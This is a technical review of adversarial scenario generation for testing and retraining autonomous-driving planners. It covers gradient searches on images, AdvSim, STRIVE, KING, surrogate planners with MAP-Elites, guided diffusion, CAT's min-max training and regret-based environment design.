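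When κ is below 10, only the number and size of the steps limit the search. Take κ = 4, a starting value of b = 0.01 and steps of 0.05 times the gradient. Each step then multiplies b by 1.6 and a by 0.69, so a dies away while b grows:

| Steps | b | Planning cost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 12 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 1,329 |

Tripling the number of steps raises the cost about twelve-thousandfold. With κ = 12, each step shrinks b by a fifth, so a procedure that keeps the scene with the highest cost would keep the first one, which does not depend on the gradient.

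Real systems need not behave like this, because their errors level off. Pixel values have a maximum, so there is a limit to how wrong an image can make the perception model's estimate. Suppose the cost from b is 10b²/(1 + b²), which matches 10b² for small changes but never exceeds 10. The best choice is then

$$b^2=\sqrt{10/\kappa}-1$$

for κ up to 10, and zero above that. With κ = 2.5 the search should stop at b = 1, where the cost is 5. With κ = 0.4 it should go on to b = 2, where the cost is 8. Here κ does what its designers intended, as long as the search takes enough steps to get there.

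Agarwal and Chinchali tested the effect of κ on 500 toy scenes, using values of 0.3, 3, 30 and 300. Scenes made with a higher κ had lower costs, as expected. But the p-values for the six comparisons between settings ranged from 0.015 to 0.048, and none would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for multiple comparisons, which requires a value below 0.0083. The effect is faint for a thousandfold change in κ and 500 scenes. We would expect this if the small number of steps, or the rule of keeping the costliest scene, largely determined the cost. The test also measured only cost, not whether a higher κ made the scenes more realistic, which is the purpose of the penalty.

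### What the cost rewards

Because Agarwal and Chinchali's cost uses the *predicted* waypoints, it can be low while the plane stays off the centre line, as the previous section noted. The one-variable example shows which errors a search on this cost favours. Suppose the centre line is really 2 metres to the aircraft's right and there are no limits on movement. The aircraft moves half the distance to wherever the perception model places the line:

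| Predicted waypoint | Movement | J, using the predicted waypoint | Cost using the true waypoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 m | 0 m | 0 | 4 |
| 2 m (correct) | 1 m | 2 | 2 |
| 4 m | 2 m | 8 | 4 |

The two wrong predictions are equally harmful when measured against the true waypoint, but J is 8 for the one that leads to too much movement and 0 for the one that leads to none. A search on J will therefore favour images in which the runway's centre line seems further away than it is, and avoid those in which it seems nearer.

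This problem affects the obstacle tasks less, at least where the controller has limits beside the obstacles. If an obstacle's edge is at 1 metre and the planner puts a waypoint at 3, on the far side, the controller has to stop at the edge, and J rises from 4.5 to 5. J therefore increases when a path goes through an obstacle, though not by much in this example. J also includes the unavoidable cost of a harder scene, which was also a problem for the robot arm, where the search raised the cost of one scene from 112 to 5,568.

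Lower planning cost is the main result that Agarwal and Chinchali report, so how J is calculated at test time matters as well. Their supplement repeats the equation and gives no separate formula for testing. The caption to the runway examples describes the cost as what results if the aircraft correctly follows the waypoint. If the tests used that equation, a model could improve its score by predicting waypoints that are closer to the truth, or just ones that require less movement. Agarwal and Chinchali also report the distance between predicted and true waypoints and, for the toy task, the number of scenes with a collision. Neither measure improves merely because the predicted waypoints require less movement.

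Scoring the movement against the true waypoints, as suggested above, needs no new data on the runway, because every training image has a label. The neural-rendering search similarly tries to push the vehicle as far as possible from its nominal path, which the altered images don't affect. In the obstacle tasks, the true waypoints change whenever the obstacles move, so the search would have to plan a new reference path at every step. This scoring would also bring back the zero gradients that appear when a command reaches its limit.

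When the cost uses the true waypoint, searching for hard images doesn't require differentiating through a simple controller. In the one-variable example without limits, the regret is exactly half the squared prediction error. For a prediction of 4 metres, the error is 2 and the regret is 4 − 2 = 2. For any controller with a quadratic cost and linear dynamics, the regret is still a weighted squared error as long as no limit is active, with different weights for errors in different waypoints. An engineer could calculate those weights once and search on the weighted error. Differentiating through the controller is worthwhile mainly where limits or obstacles change what the vehicle can do.

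### Labels for the new images

Each new image needs a correct label before the perception model can learn from it. The printed algorithm copies the original image's waypoints, but according to the supplement, this happens only in the runway task. In the toy and arm tasks, the search moves the obstacles, so the old path may run through one. For these tasks, Agarwal and Chinchali use a Frenet planner, a conventional program that describes positions by their distance along a reference path and their sideways offset from it, and searches for a smooth, collision-free route. The planner also produced the original labels, using the exact positions of the obstacles. A decoded image contains only pixels, so those positions first have to be recovered from it, and any error carries over into the label.

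They argue that fog or darkness doesn't move the aircraft on the runway, so the correct waypoint stays the same. They add that adversarial training has always reused labels this way. But adversarial training strictly limits how much it changes an image, so a picture of a cat remains a picture of a cat. This search has no strict limit, and its labels are distances and angles, which a small shift in the picture can make wrong.

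A decoder redraws the whole scene, including the centre line, so it can make the original label wrong. Suppose the line is 2 metres away in the original image, and the perception model estimates 4 metres from the altered image. If the altered image still shows the line at 2 metres and fog caused the error, the original label is correct and training on it is useful. If the decoder has moved the line to 4 metres, the model's estimate is correct, and training on the original label teaches the model to underestimate the distance. J is 8 in both cases, so the algorithm can't distinguish them. Worse, moving the line is an easy way to raise J, so the search may favour wrongly labelled images.

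The penalty on latent distance offers limited protection because it treats changes of the same size alike, whether they alter the light or the position of the line. A simulator with separate settings for lighting and line position would solve the problem, since the search could change only the lighting. With a VAE, an engineer could measure the line's position in each decoded image and discard the images in which it had moved.

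A label can also be correct but impossible to infer from the image. Agarwal and Chinchali show one image in which the centre line is blurred as if by fog and another, resembling night, in which it is only faintly visible. If the search goes further and erases the line, the label still gives the aircraft's true position, but the image no longer contains the evidence for it. The planner also receives a few past waypoints and may sensibly learn to rely on them when the line isn't visible. Without them, a model that minimises squared error learns to predict the average of all the positions that could have produced the image. If the aircraft is as often 2 metres left of the line as 2 metres right, that average is zero.

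In poor visibility, such a model would estimate that the aircraft is on the centre line wherever it is. Its J would be very low, and its waypoint error might also be lower than that of a model that makes erratic estimates in the dark. However, the aircraft would never correct its course, and a closed-loop test would expose this failure.

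## Searching for hard behaviour by other road users

Another driver who cuts in or brakes without warning can mislead a planner, just as fog can. To find such scenarios, a search keeps the light and weather fixed and changes how other vehicles move over several seconds.

The method that Agarwal and Chinchali used for images doesn't carry over directly. When a search moves another vehicle closer, the car under test (the test car) may brake or steer away, and the search has to allow for that response. Rendering also takes far more computation. A planner that drives from six cameras needs realistic video from each of them, and Seyam and colleagues used about 1.4 hours of GPU time to render one 5.4-second scene. A search that tried dozens of movements per scene would have to render video for each one.

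### From steering and acceleration to a path

If a search could place a vehicle anywhere at any moment, it might produce a car that slides sideways into its victim. Most designs therefore let the search choose only the attacking vehicle's acceleration a and steering angle δ at each time step. A kinematic bicycle model, which treats a car as if it had one front wheel and one rear wheel, turns these commands into a path. A simple version is:

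$$x_{t+1}=x_t+v_t\cos\theta_t\,\Delta t,\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t+v_t\sin\theta_t\,\Delta t$$

$$\theta_{t+1}=\theta_t+\frac{v_t}{\ell}\tan\delta_t\,\Delta t,\qquad v_{t+1}=v_t+a_t\,\Delta t$$

Here x and y are the car's position, θ is its heading, v is its speed, ℓ is the distance between the axles and Δt is the length of a time step. A stationary car can't turn in this model, because θ changes only when v is not zero. The equations are differentiable, so a program can calculate how an early command affects all later positions. For example, an extra 1 metre per second squared of acceleration for a quarter of a second adds 0.25 metres per second to the speed, which puts the car about a metre further along four seconds later.

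The gradient has to account for how the test car reacts to the attacker. Suppose the attacker is just ahead of the test car, and braking slightly harder leaves the attacker 1 metre further back. If the test car doesn't react, the gap shrinks by 1 metre. If the test car also brakes and ends up 0.4 metres further back, the gap shrinks by only 0.6 metres. A gradient that ignores this reaction is too large but has the right sign. If the test car instead ends up 1.2 metres further back, the gap grows by 0.2 metres, and the same gradient leads the search in the wrong direction. Computing the correct gradient requires differentiating through the planner and whatever produces its input, which may be a video renderer.

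### AdvSim, STRIVE and KING

*AdvSim* (Wang, Pun and colleagues, 2021) searched for hard behaviour without using gradients. It took recorded city traffic, changed one vehicle's path and edited the laser-scanner (LiDAR) data to match, including what the moved vehicle now hid from view. It then ran the complete driving system on the edited data and scored the system's plan for collisions and for distance from the human driver's path. The search needed 75 runs per scene and used Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far to pick the next path to try.

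AdvSim can find crashes that begin with a vehicle that is hidden or that the system's object detector puts in the wrong place, because the edited data passes through that detector. But the test is open-loop, with a single five-second plan per scene. The attacker also has to stay clear of the human driver's path, so that this path can serve as the training label.

*Generating Useful Accident-Prone Driving Scenarios via a Learned Traffic Prior* (Rempe, Philion and colleagues, 2021) presented STRIVE, which searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder trained on nuScenes traffic. Each vehicle has a latent vector that decodes into a path. The search changes these vectors to bring some vehicle close to the test car, and penalises movements that the traffic model rates as unlikely. The penalty is nearly zero for the vehicle nearest to a collision, because the recorded traffic contained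 no collisions and a full penalty made them hard to produce.

The planner under test was rule-based and provided no gradients. Rempe and colleagues therefore gave the test car a latent vector too, and kept adjusting it so that the decoded path matched the one the real planner drove. The decoded path served as a surrogate for the planner, with a final position error of 1.23 metres, for a car about 4 metres long. STRIVE raised the planner's collision rate from 1.2% to 27.4%. A further search, with the other vehicles' paths fixed, found a safe route for the test car in 86.8% of the collision scenes. The team discarded the rest.

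*KING* (Hanselmann, Renz and colleagues, 2022) lets the planner react at every step in the CARLA driving simulator but leaves its reaction out of the gradient. The objective is the average distance between the test car and the nearest attacker, with penalties for attackers that leave the road or hit each other. Within 180 seconds of computing per route, KING caused a collision in 82.5% of scenes, against 68.3% for the best gradient-free method. Using the complete gradient lowered KING's rate to 75.8%, because each step took about 1.7 times as long. Hanselmann and colleagues expect the omitted part of the gradient to matter more as planners become better at avoiding attacks. This is consistent with the braking example, where only a strong reaction reversed the sign.

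All three teams then used the generated scenes to improve the system under test, two of them by retraining neural planners. The KING team took its labels from a rule-based driver with access to exact positions, and dropped the scenes that this driver couldn't solve. Rempe and colleagues instead tried many combinations of settings for their rule-based planner and kept the one with the fewest collisions.

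| Search | Test scenes | Collisions before | After using generated scenes | After other training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvSim | Generated | 32.0% | 17.7% | 21.1% (recorded hard scenes) |
| AdvSim | Original recordings | 8.5% | 7.3% | 7.0% (recorded hard scenes) |
| STRIVE | Generated | 68.6% | 51.4% | – |
| STRIVE | Original recordings | 4.6% | 6.0% | – |
| KING | Generated | 100% | 28.6% | 57.1% (ordinary data only) |
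| KING | Hand-made intersections | 17.5% | 8.1% | 19.5% (ordinary data only) |

The fall in KING's crash rate from 100% to 28.6% overstates the benefit of training on its scenarios. The rate starts at 100% because the team kept only scenes in which the original planner crashed. The attackers also repeat fixed paths during the test, so almost any change in driving style may avoid some of them, and further training on ordinary data alone cut the rate to 57.1%. The hand-made intersections are better evidence because KING's search did not produce them and further training on ordinary data alone brought no improvement there.

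Training on AdvSim's scenes gave results 3.4 percentage points better than training on recorded hard scenes on generated tests, but no better on the original recordings. The benefit also depended on which system the test scenes targeted. Retraining a planner called P3 cut its collisions by 45% on scenes generated against P3, but by only 17% to 22% on scenes generated against three other systems.

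The new settings from STRIVE made the planner too aggressive in ordinary traffic. Adding separate settings for dangerous moments and a learned switch between the two groups brought the collision rate in ordinary traffic back to 4.6%, with a collision rate of 54.3% on the generated scenes. Most attacks from the front or behind defeated every setting because the planner could not change lanes. The search had exposed a design flaw that more data of the same kind could not have fixed.

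### How often detected vehicles still cause crashes

None of these searches produced realistic video for a planner that drives from cameras. Seyam and colleagues did so in October 2026, and they reduced the computation needed by leaving both the renderer and the perception model out of the search. They justified this by the finding, mentioned earlier, that DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its NeuroNCAP crashes, and SparseDrive in 95.8%.

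They judged this from the detections that the planner itself uses. Their detection threshold was lenient, but the result does not depend much on it. When they raised the required detection rate from 0.3 to 0.7, DiffusionDrive's figure fell from 97.8% to 89.3%. The detection rate was 0.91 within 15 metres and 0.84 beyond.

The 95.9% detection rate in crashes is less striking given that DiffusionDrive also detected the other vehicle 92% of the time in runs without a crash. If a planner detects nearly every vehicle, nearly all its crashes will involve detected vehicles, whatever caused them. Still, the 95.9% shows that detecting the missed vehicles could have prevented very few of these crashes.

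Their counts also allow a comparison of how often DiffusionDrive crashed with and without detection:

| Scenario | Crash rate when detected | Crash rate when missed |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary vehicle | 8% | 0% |
| Head-on vehicle | 56% | 79% |
| Vehicle from the side | 50% | no missed vehicles |
| All runs | 30% | 17% |

Across all runs, the planner crashed less often when it had failed to detect the vehicle, because most undetected vehicles were stationary ones that it avoided anyway. In head-on scenarios, it crashed more often after a missed detection, so detection still matters there, although only about 6% of those runs had one.

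Some of the crashes may still come from wrong estimates of the other vehicle's position or speed, and this analysis can't separate those errors from planning errors. Fremont and colleagues settled the same question for TaxiNet by giving the controller true positions. A similar test of DiffusionDrive would show how many crashes remain when its planning stage receives exact information about the other vehicle.

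### A surrogate made from the planner's own parts

SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive each have a perception stage that turns images into a set of internal features c, and a planning head that turns those features into a path τ. Seyam and colleagues copied the planning head and froze its weights. In front of it they put a small neural network, the adapter, which takes an exact description b of the scene from above instead of images. The description contains the position and past movement of each road user, the lanes, the test car's own state and the navigation instruction. The surrogate planner is then

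$$\hat\pi(b)=f_{\text{head}}\big(A_\theta(b)\big)$$

where A is the adapter and θ its weights. To train it, the team ran the real planner on nuScenes recordings and stored the features and paths it produced. The adapter learns to reproduce both:

$$L(\theta)=\lVert A_\theta(b)-c\rVert^2+0.1\,\lVert\hat\pi(b)-\tau\rVert^2$$

The second term is included because a small error in the features can change the path greatly, much as a small prediction error can have a large planning cost. The adapter has 0.83 million weights, compared with 86 million in SparseDrive and 92 million in DiffusionDrive. Since the head is an exact copy, mistakes in the head should also appear in the surrogate.

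DiffusionDrive's head scores several possible paths and selects the best one. A slight change in the scene usually doesn't alter which path is selected, so the gradient doesn't reflect how close another path is to being selected. Seyam and colleagues therefore also replaced this abrupt selection with a smoother one in the surrogate.

### Generating attacks and keeping them varied

The search adjusts an attacker's acceleration and steering commands, and the bicycle model turns them into a path. The program writes that path into the scene description, and the surrogate predicts how the test car would respond. The objective combines the closeness and timing terms described earlier with terms that keep the attacker on the road, clear of other vehicles and within realistic limits on steering, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). Each attack takes 40 gradient steps. The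 surrogate replans at several points in the scenario, so the gradient includes the test car's predicted reaction to the attacker, which KING left out.

A search of this kind tends to find the same failure repeatedly. To prevent this, Seyam and colleagues used MAP-Elites, an algorithm from Mouret and Clune's *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015) designed to return many different good solutions. The user chooses a few features and divides their possible values into a grid. Each cell keeps only the best solution found with that combination of features. In one of Mouret and Clune's examples, the result would be the fastest robot for each combination of height and weight. The basic algorithm repeatedly picks a stored solution, alters it at random and measures the result. The new solution enters its cell if the cell is empty or holds a worse solution.

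For the attacks, the two features are the angle of approach and the time gap at the point of contact, each divided into five ranges. The best attack in a cell is the one that comes closest to the test car. Suppose the search finds a cut-in that passes within half a metre and a head-on approach that passes at 2 metres. MAP-Elites keeps both because they belong to different cells, so later attempts may improve the head-on approach, which an ordinary optimiser would discard. Seyam and colleagues allowed up to 60 optimisations per scene and stopped early after 15 without progress.

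Seyam and colleagues kept only the closest attack in the grid for each original scene. The grid therefore guarantees variety among the candidates for one scene, but not among the 50 scenes in the final set. The scenes for DiffusionDrive were mostly cut-ins, with hardly any head-on attacks, while those for SparseDrive also included head-on attacks and vehicles braking ahead. Seyam and colleagues attribute the narrow range to a weakness in the DiffusionDrive planner. The planner must play some part, because the same procedure produced more variety against SparseDrive. But the selection rule also favours whichever manoeuvre gets closest, and choosing attacks from different cells might have given a more balanced set.

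An empty cell also does not prove that a planner is safe against that kind of attack. Mouret and Clune point out that a cell can stay empty because no solution exists or because the search failed to find one. The search is automatic but still depends on human choices. Its designers picked the two features and gave each scene a single attacking vehicle, with no attacks by pedestrians or cyclists.

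### Escape paths as training labels

For each attack, a geometric solver fixes the attacker's path and searches for the test car's best escape. The car has to stay on the road, avoid everyone else, stay within its physical limits and keep to the route. The solver again uses a MAP-Elites grid, with one axis from braking to accelerating and another from left to right. It often finds several distinct escapes, such as stopping, swerving or speeding up to get past. The escape that leaves the most room becomes the label.

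Seyam and colleagues reject an attack if a solver finds no path that keeps the test car at least 4 metres from the attacker, assuming the car takes one second to react. At 14 metres per second, the car travels 14 metres in that time. This rule removed 15% of the attacks. Some of those may have been avoidable, because a solver can miss a path that exists and a gap narrower than 4 metres might still have prevented a collision.

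The labels avoid a problem with Agarwal and Chinchali's images, in which a decoder could move the runway's centre line by an unknown amount. Here the program has the position of every vehicle before it creates any pixels. The weak point is the video generator, MagicDriveV2, which has to draw the attacker where the description places it. To help with this, the team recalculates each scene's maps, vehicle outlines and visibility to match both the attack and the escape. If the cameras follow the escape path, as this implies, the training video contains only views from a car that reacted correctly. A planner that reacts half a second late would see views missing from the video.

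### What the surrogate saves and what it misses

Even a gradient-free search with the real planner would need a separate video for every candidate. Seyam and colleagues estimate that this would take 4,300 GPU hours for 50 scenes, compared with about 30 for their own search and 70 for rendering its results. Those 4,300 hours are roughly enough for 60 candidates per scene. The surrogate search runs up to 60 optimisations of 40 steps each, so an equally thorough search with the real planner would probably take much longer.

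The saving depends on rendering that takes a lot of compute. AdvSim's 75 runs took less than four minutes of GPU time per scene, since editing a laser scan takes much less compute than generating video from six cameras. *CriticalScenes* (2026) describes another way to produce realistic video, by placing conflicts 5 to 15 seconds ahead on the test car's recorded path. This requires no search against a planner, but the scenes are not tailored to any particular planner's weaknesses.

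Seyam and colleagues checked the surrogates on 5,119 moments of ordinary nuScenes driving. The surrogate's path was 0.62 metres from SparseDrive's on average and 0.64 metres from DiffusionDrive's. That is about as far as each planner's path was from the human driver's. They also compared which moments led to a planned collision within three seconds:

| | SparseDrive | DiffusionDrive |
|---|---|---|
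| Precision: share of the surrogate's collisions that the planner also had | 0.603 | 0.673 |
| Recall: share of the planner's collisions that the surrogate also had | 0.573 | 0.544 |

Planned collisions are rare in ordinary traffic, at 1.6% of moments for SparseDrive and 1.3% for DiffusionDrive. A moment where the surrogate predicted a collision was therefore 38 and 51 times as likely, respectively, to contain a real one as a moment picked at random. DiffusionDrive had only about 68 planned collisions, of which its surrogate reproduced 37, so the true recall could easily be anywhere from 43% to 66%.

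The team tested the attacks more directly by rendering them as video and running the real planners on them. SparseDrive hit the attacker in 32 of its 50 scenes and DiffusionDrive in 26. In the scenes without a collision, the surrogate may have been wrong, the real planner may have reacted differently to generated video, or the attack may only have come close to a collision in the first place. Seyam and colleagues kept these scenes for training, arguing that the planner can still learn from them because the escape path leaves more room than necessary.

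They regard low recall as acceptable, because a missed failure reduces coverage but doesn't add a bad training example. However, if the real planner would crash in a situation that the surrogate handles safely, the gradient doesn't steer the search there, and a longer search may not help. Some of these gaps follow from the design. Since the adapter receives exact positions, the surrogate can't reproduce a crash caused by perception detecting a car late or misjudging its speed. AdvSim could find such failures, because it ran the whole system.

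The search can keep changing a scene until the surrogate crashes, and one cut-in may teach the planner to handle many others, so a recall of 0.544 doesn't mean that the search misses nearly half of all types of failure. The greater danger is a type of failure that the surrogate never shows, because it would be missing from both the training scenes and any test scenes made with the same surrogate. An independent test such as NeuroNCAP is therefore more informative than new attacks from the same search. On NeuroNCAP, fine-tuning on the generated scenes roughly halved both planners' collision rates.

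### Guided diffusion for testing

A diffusion model generates a traffic scene by starting with random noise and removing it in steps until realistic paths remain. Pal, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *One Diffusion Model, Two Roles*, trained such a model on human driving from the nuPlan benchmark and used it to control a hostile vehicle. At each step, guidance nudges that vehicle's path in the direction that lowers an energy function E, which is low for the behaviour the tester wants. The ideal result would be samples from

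$$p(x)\propto q(x)\,e^{-\beta E(x)}$$

where q(x) is the probability of path x in ordinary traffic and β sets the strength of the guidance. Suppose a smooth cut-in is a thousand times rarer in the data than staying in lane, but its energy is lower by 2. With β = 1, guidance multiplies its relative frequency by e², or about 7.4, so the model would still rarely produce one. With β = 5, the factor is about 22,000 and cut-ins dominate. A tester can thus trade realism against danger without training the model again.

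The planner under test can be a black box, because the gradient passes through the energy function and the diffusion model but not through the planner. The hostile vehicle replans during the simulation, so it responds to the test car. Pal and colleagues found that an energy function rewarding a short time to collision could send the hostile vehicle straight at the test car's current position, which left the test car no time to react. They therefore aimed the hostile vehicle at a position the test car would reach slightly later.

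Two other energy functions describe particular manoeuvres. The cut-in function is the average squared distance between the attacker and the centre of the test car's lane, and the braking function penalises the attacker for moving faster than a chosen slowdown allows. Neither contains the test car's planning cost. In this respect they are more like scripted hazards, with a learned traffic model to make the movement natural, than like the searches of KING or Seyam and colleagues.

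Pal and colleagues tested a combination of these two manoeuvres in 25 scenes they chose by hand. An existing planner's nuPlan score fell from 80.5 to 67.3, while that of their own newer planner fell further, from 84.7 to 54.0. Collisions in which the test car was at fault rose from 4% to 23% for the existing planner and to 26% for the new one. In the cut-in and braking examples they examined, neither planner tried to steer round the attacker. The attacker's speed and acceleration stayed about as close to normal driving as in SAFE-SIM, an earlier diffusion-based method.

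Other generators change different parts of this approach. *RiskFlow* (2026) replaces repeated noise removal with a single step to speed up generation. *Proposal-Conditioned Latent Diffusion for Closed-Loop Traffic Scenario Generation* (2026) applies the guidance to a compact latent description of the vehicles' actions. *Safety-Critical Scenarios Emerge from Initial Scenes* (2026) searches for dangerous starting arrangements instead of changing the other drivers' behaviour. Its danger score has no gradient, so it uses reinforcement learning, which adjusts the generator by trial and error.

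Pal and colleagues tested both planners on their scenes but retrained neither on them. Training would require a correct response for each scene, and guidance supplies only the attack. The temporal lead makes unavoidable crashes less likely, but it doesn't guarantee that the test car has a safe way out.

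## Training on the scenarios: repeated search, solvability and order of difficulty

Training a planner on scenes with high planning cost changes which situations it fails in. It may now brake in time for the cut-ins that the search found, but handle some other manoeuvre worse than before. An engineer therefore has to decide whether to repeat the search, which scenes to leave out and how often to use the rest.

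Most experiments on these decisions use reinforcement learning. The driving system, called a policy, drives through many short simulated episodes. It receives a reward for progress and a penalty for crashing, and training makes the actions that led to a higher total reward (the return) more likely. Unlike an imitation learner, the policy doesn't need an escape path as a label for each attack, because the simulator scores whatever it does.

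### Three training loops

The simplest loop searches once and retrains once, as Agarwal and Chinchali did:

```
SINGLE PASS
train the policy on the original scenes
for each original scene:
    search for a harder version against this policy
retrain once on the original and harder scenes
```

These scenes become less useful as the policy learns, because they target the weaknesses it had before retraining. More of them become easy, and none targets a mistake that retraining introduces. This could matter a good deal, since DiffusionDrive gained only about a third as much from scenes aimed at another planner, and a heavily retrained policy is to some extent a different planner.

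Repeating the search keeps the scenes up to date:

```
ALTERNATING
repeat:
    pick an original scene
    search for a harder version against the current policy
    train the policy on the harder version
```

This loop can oscillate. Suppose a policy can brake early or late. If the car ahead stops suddenly, only early braking avoids a crash. If the car ahead slows gently while another follows close behind, early braking causes a rear-end collision and late braking is safe. Training on sudden stops teaches the policy to brake early, so the next search finds the case with the close follower. Training on that case teaches the policy to brake late, which makes sudden stops dangerous again. Training on both situations together would push the policy to check for a car behind before choosing when to brake.

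Henry Liu, who directs the University of Michigan's Mcity test site, describes a similar pattern, which he calls the seesaw problem, in University of Michigan Engineering's *Self-driving cars* (2026). Engineers train a system to solve one problem, and later another side of that problem or an entirely new one appears.

A library of old and new scenes makes oscillation less likely:

```
GROWING LIBRARY
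library = original scenes
repeat:
    estimate how hard each library scene is for the current policy
    pick a scene, favouring the hard ones
    sometimes search for a harder version and add it to the library
    train the policy on the chosen or newly made scene
```

The difficulty estimates now become outdated instead, and updating them requires driving through every scene again. RADIUM repairs a policy against many sampled failures at once, which is another way to avoid focusing on a single worst case.

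### The min-max objective

The alternating loop is an attempt to solve

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_{f\in\mathcal F}\;J(\pi,f)$$

Here π is the policy, f is the behaviour of everything around it, and J is the expected return. For each policy, the inner minimum finds the behaviour in the set 𝓕 that gives the lowest return. The outer maximum picks the policy with the highest worst-case return. The choice of 𝓕 matters a great deal, because if it allows other cars to ram the test car at any moment, the best policy may be to stay parked.

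Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017) made this objective well known in robotics with *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. They trained simulated walking and balancing robots while a second network, the adversary, pushed on each robot's body with limited force. The adversary's reward was the negative of the robot's. The robot and the adversary took turns training, starting with the robot, and each was held fixed while the other trained. The resulting policies coped better with changes in mass and friction than policies trained by the same algorithm without an adversary.

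Alternating training is not guaranteed to converge in general. In a simple example, J = xy, the policy adjusts x to raise J and the adversary adjusts y to lower it. The equilibrium is x = y = 0, but if both follow their gradients at the same time with a step size of 0.1, they spiral outward, and their distance from the equilibrium grows by about 0.5% per step.

### CAT: choosing an attack from likely paths

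In *CAT* (closed-loop adversarial training), Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) applied the min-max objective to driving in recorded traffic. They replayed 500 nine-second scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset in the MetaDrive simulator. The policy was rewarded for progress towards its destination and penalised for collisions. Because a collision also ends the episode, they argue that the attack that gives the policy the lowest return is the one most likely to cause a collision.

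The search changes the path of one other vehicle. A traffic-forecasting network, trained on ordinary driving, looks at the first second of the scene and proposes 32 paths that this vehicle might take, each with a probability. CAT also keeps the policy's last five drives through the same scene as a guess at what it will do next. The score of a candidate path y is

$$\text{score}(y)=P(y)\sum_{j=1}^{5}P(e_j)\,P(\text{crash}\mid e_j,y)$$

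where e_j is one of the five recorded drives. The crash term is zero if the two vehicles never touch and slightly below one if they do, with a small discount for later collisions. CAT replays the path with the highest score.

Leaving out the discount and weighting the five drives equally, a choice between three paths might look like this:

| Path of the other vehicle | Probability in ordinary traffic | Recorded drives it would hit | Score |
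|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in lane | 0.70 | 0 of 5 | 0 |
| Cuts in | 0.10 | 3 of 5 | 0.06 |
| Swerves sharply | 0.02 | 5 of 5 | 0.02 |

CAT picks the cut-in, although the swerve would hit the test car more reliably. But the probability term keeps attacks plausible only when there is a choice of attacks that would hit the car. If the cut-in hit nothing, CAT would pick the swerve.

This search needs neither gradients nor a model of the policy. It took 3.3 seconds per scene, compared with 153 for STRIVE, and caused crashes about as often as STRIVE (69% against 66%, for a policy already trained on this dataset). Over 5,000 episodes, the search would take about five hours, compared with about nine days for STRIVE. The recorded drives can still be out of date. With 400 training scenes drawn at random, the policy returns to a given scene about once every 400 episodes, so the oldest of the five drives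 may be some 2,000 episodes old.

Zhang and colleagues trained policies from scratch in four ways and tested them on 100 other scenes, first with the recorded traffic and then with attacks that CAT generated against each policy:

| Training | Crashes, recorded traffic | Route completed | Crashes, attacks | Route completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded traffic only | 19.9% | 72.9% | 43.3% | 63.5% |
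| Attacks written as rules | 15.6% | 62.4% | 30.3% | 56.7% |
| Attacks searched once | 17.2% | 68.9% | 37.0% | 63.5% |
| Attacks searched repeatedly (CAT) | 13.4% | 72.5% | 28.2% | 67.6% |

The policy trained with repeated search crashed least, and in recorded traffic it completed almost as much of the route as the policy trained without attacks. Under attack, its crash rate was 8.8 percentage points lower than that of the policy trained with a single search, but repetition may not explain the whole difference. The single search aimed its attacks at the human driver's recorded path rather than at a policy, so the two conditions also differed in their target.

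Rule-based attacks, a form of scripted hazard, reduced crashes nearly as much as CAT did. The gap was about two points in both tests, and the spreads between runs overlapped. CAT's clearest advantage over rule-based attacks was that its policy still made progress along the route. The policy trained on rule-based attacks crashed less than one trained on recorded traffic, but it completed about ten percentage points less of the route, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to excessive caution.

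The test scenes were new, but the attacks came from the same generator that CAT used in training. We therefore can't infer from the results under attack how these policies would handle a different kind of hazard.

### When every action ends in a crash

The min-max objective favours the scenario with the lowest return, and that may be one in which nothing helps. Suppose a policy chooses between three responses, with a return of 2 for getting through safely and −10 for a crash:

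| Response | Solvable scene | Unsolvable scene |
|---|---|---|
| Brake | 2 | −10 |
| Swerve | −10 | −10 |
| Carry on | −10 | −10 |

If the policy tries each response equally often, its average return in the solvable scene is −6. Braking returns 8 more than this average and each other response returns 4 less, so training makes braking more likely. In the unsolvable scene, every response returns −10, which is also the average, so training doesn't favour any of them.

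The policy can then learn bad behaviour from small differences in reward. CAT's reward includes progress, so a policy that can't avoid a crash gets slightly more reward if it travels further before the impact. The policy can also learn to avoid whatever usually comes before the crash. If unavoidable collisions begin with an ordinary car in the next lane, it may hang back from all such cars. Penalising impact speed would remove part of the problem, because braking would still get more reward than accelerating.

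Searches can produce many unsolvable scenes. In *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), 300 simulated runs of an automated truck contained nine collisions. Four were classed as unavoidable because the truck would have had to brake harder than 7 metres per second squared, its physical limit. A truck that approaches a stationary vehicle at 14 metres per second needs a deceleration of 8.2 to stop within 12 metres, but only 4.9 to stop within 20. The rule ignores steering, so it may class some crashes as unavoidable when the truck could have steered around the obstacle.

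Mei, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *From Attacks to Curricula*, write the requirement as a constraint on the search:

$$\min_{\phi'}\;J(\pi,\phi')\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{\pi'}\,J(\pi',\phi')\ \ge\ \delta$$

The search picks the scene φ′ that is worst for the current policy π among those where some other policy π′ could reach a return of at least δ. As with regret, the highest return any policy could reach has to be estimated using a capable reference driver.

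### Regret as a way to design training environments

A search that maximises regret (here, the best possible return minus the policy's own) avoids unsolvable scenes without a separate constraint, because regret is close to zero when every policy crashes. Regret is also close to zero in easy scenes.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020) introduced PAIRED, a training method built on this idea. One network designs environments, such as mazes, and two others try to solve them. The protagonist is the policy that the engineer wants to train, and the antagonist provides the reference. The designer's reward is the antagonist's return minus the protagonist's, so it gains nothing from a maze that neither can solve. It does best with a maze that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't yet. As the protagonist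 improves, the designer has to make harder mazes.

Dennis and colleagues compared PAIRED with domain randomisation, which placed the walls at random, and with a designer trained only to minimise the protagonist's return. Policies trained with PAIRED transferred better to unfamiliar mazes than those from either alternative. The return-minimising objective did not reward the designer for keeping its mazes solvable.

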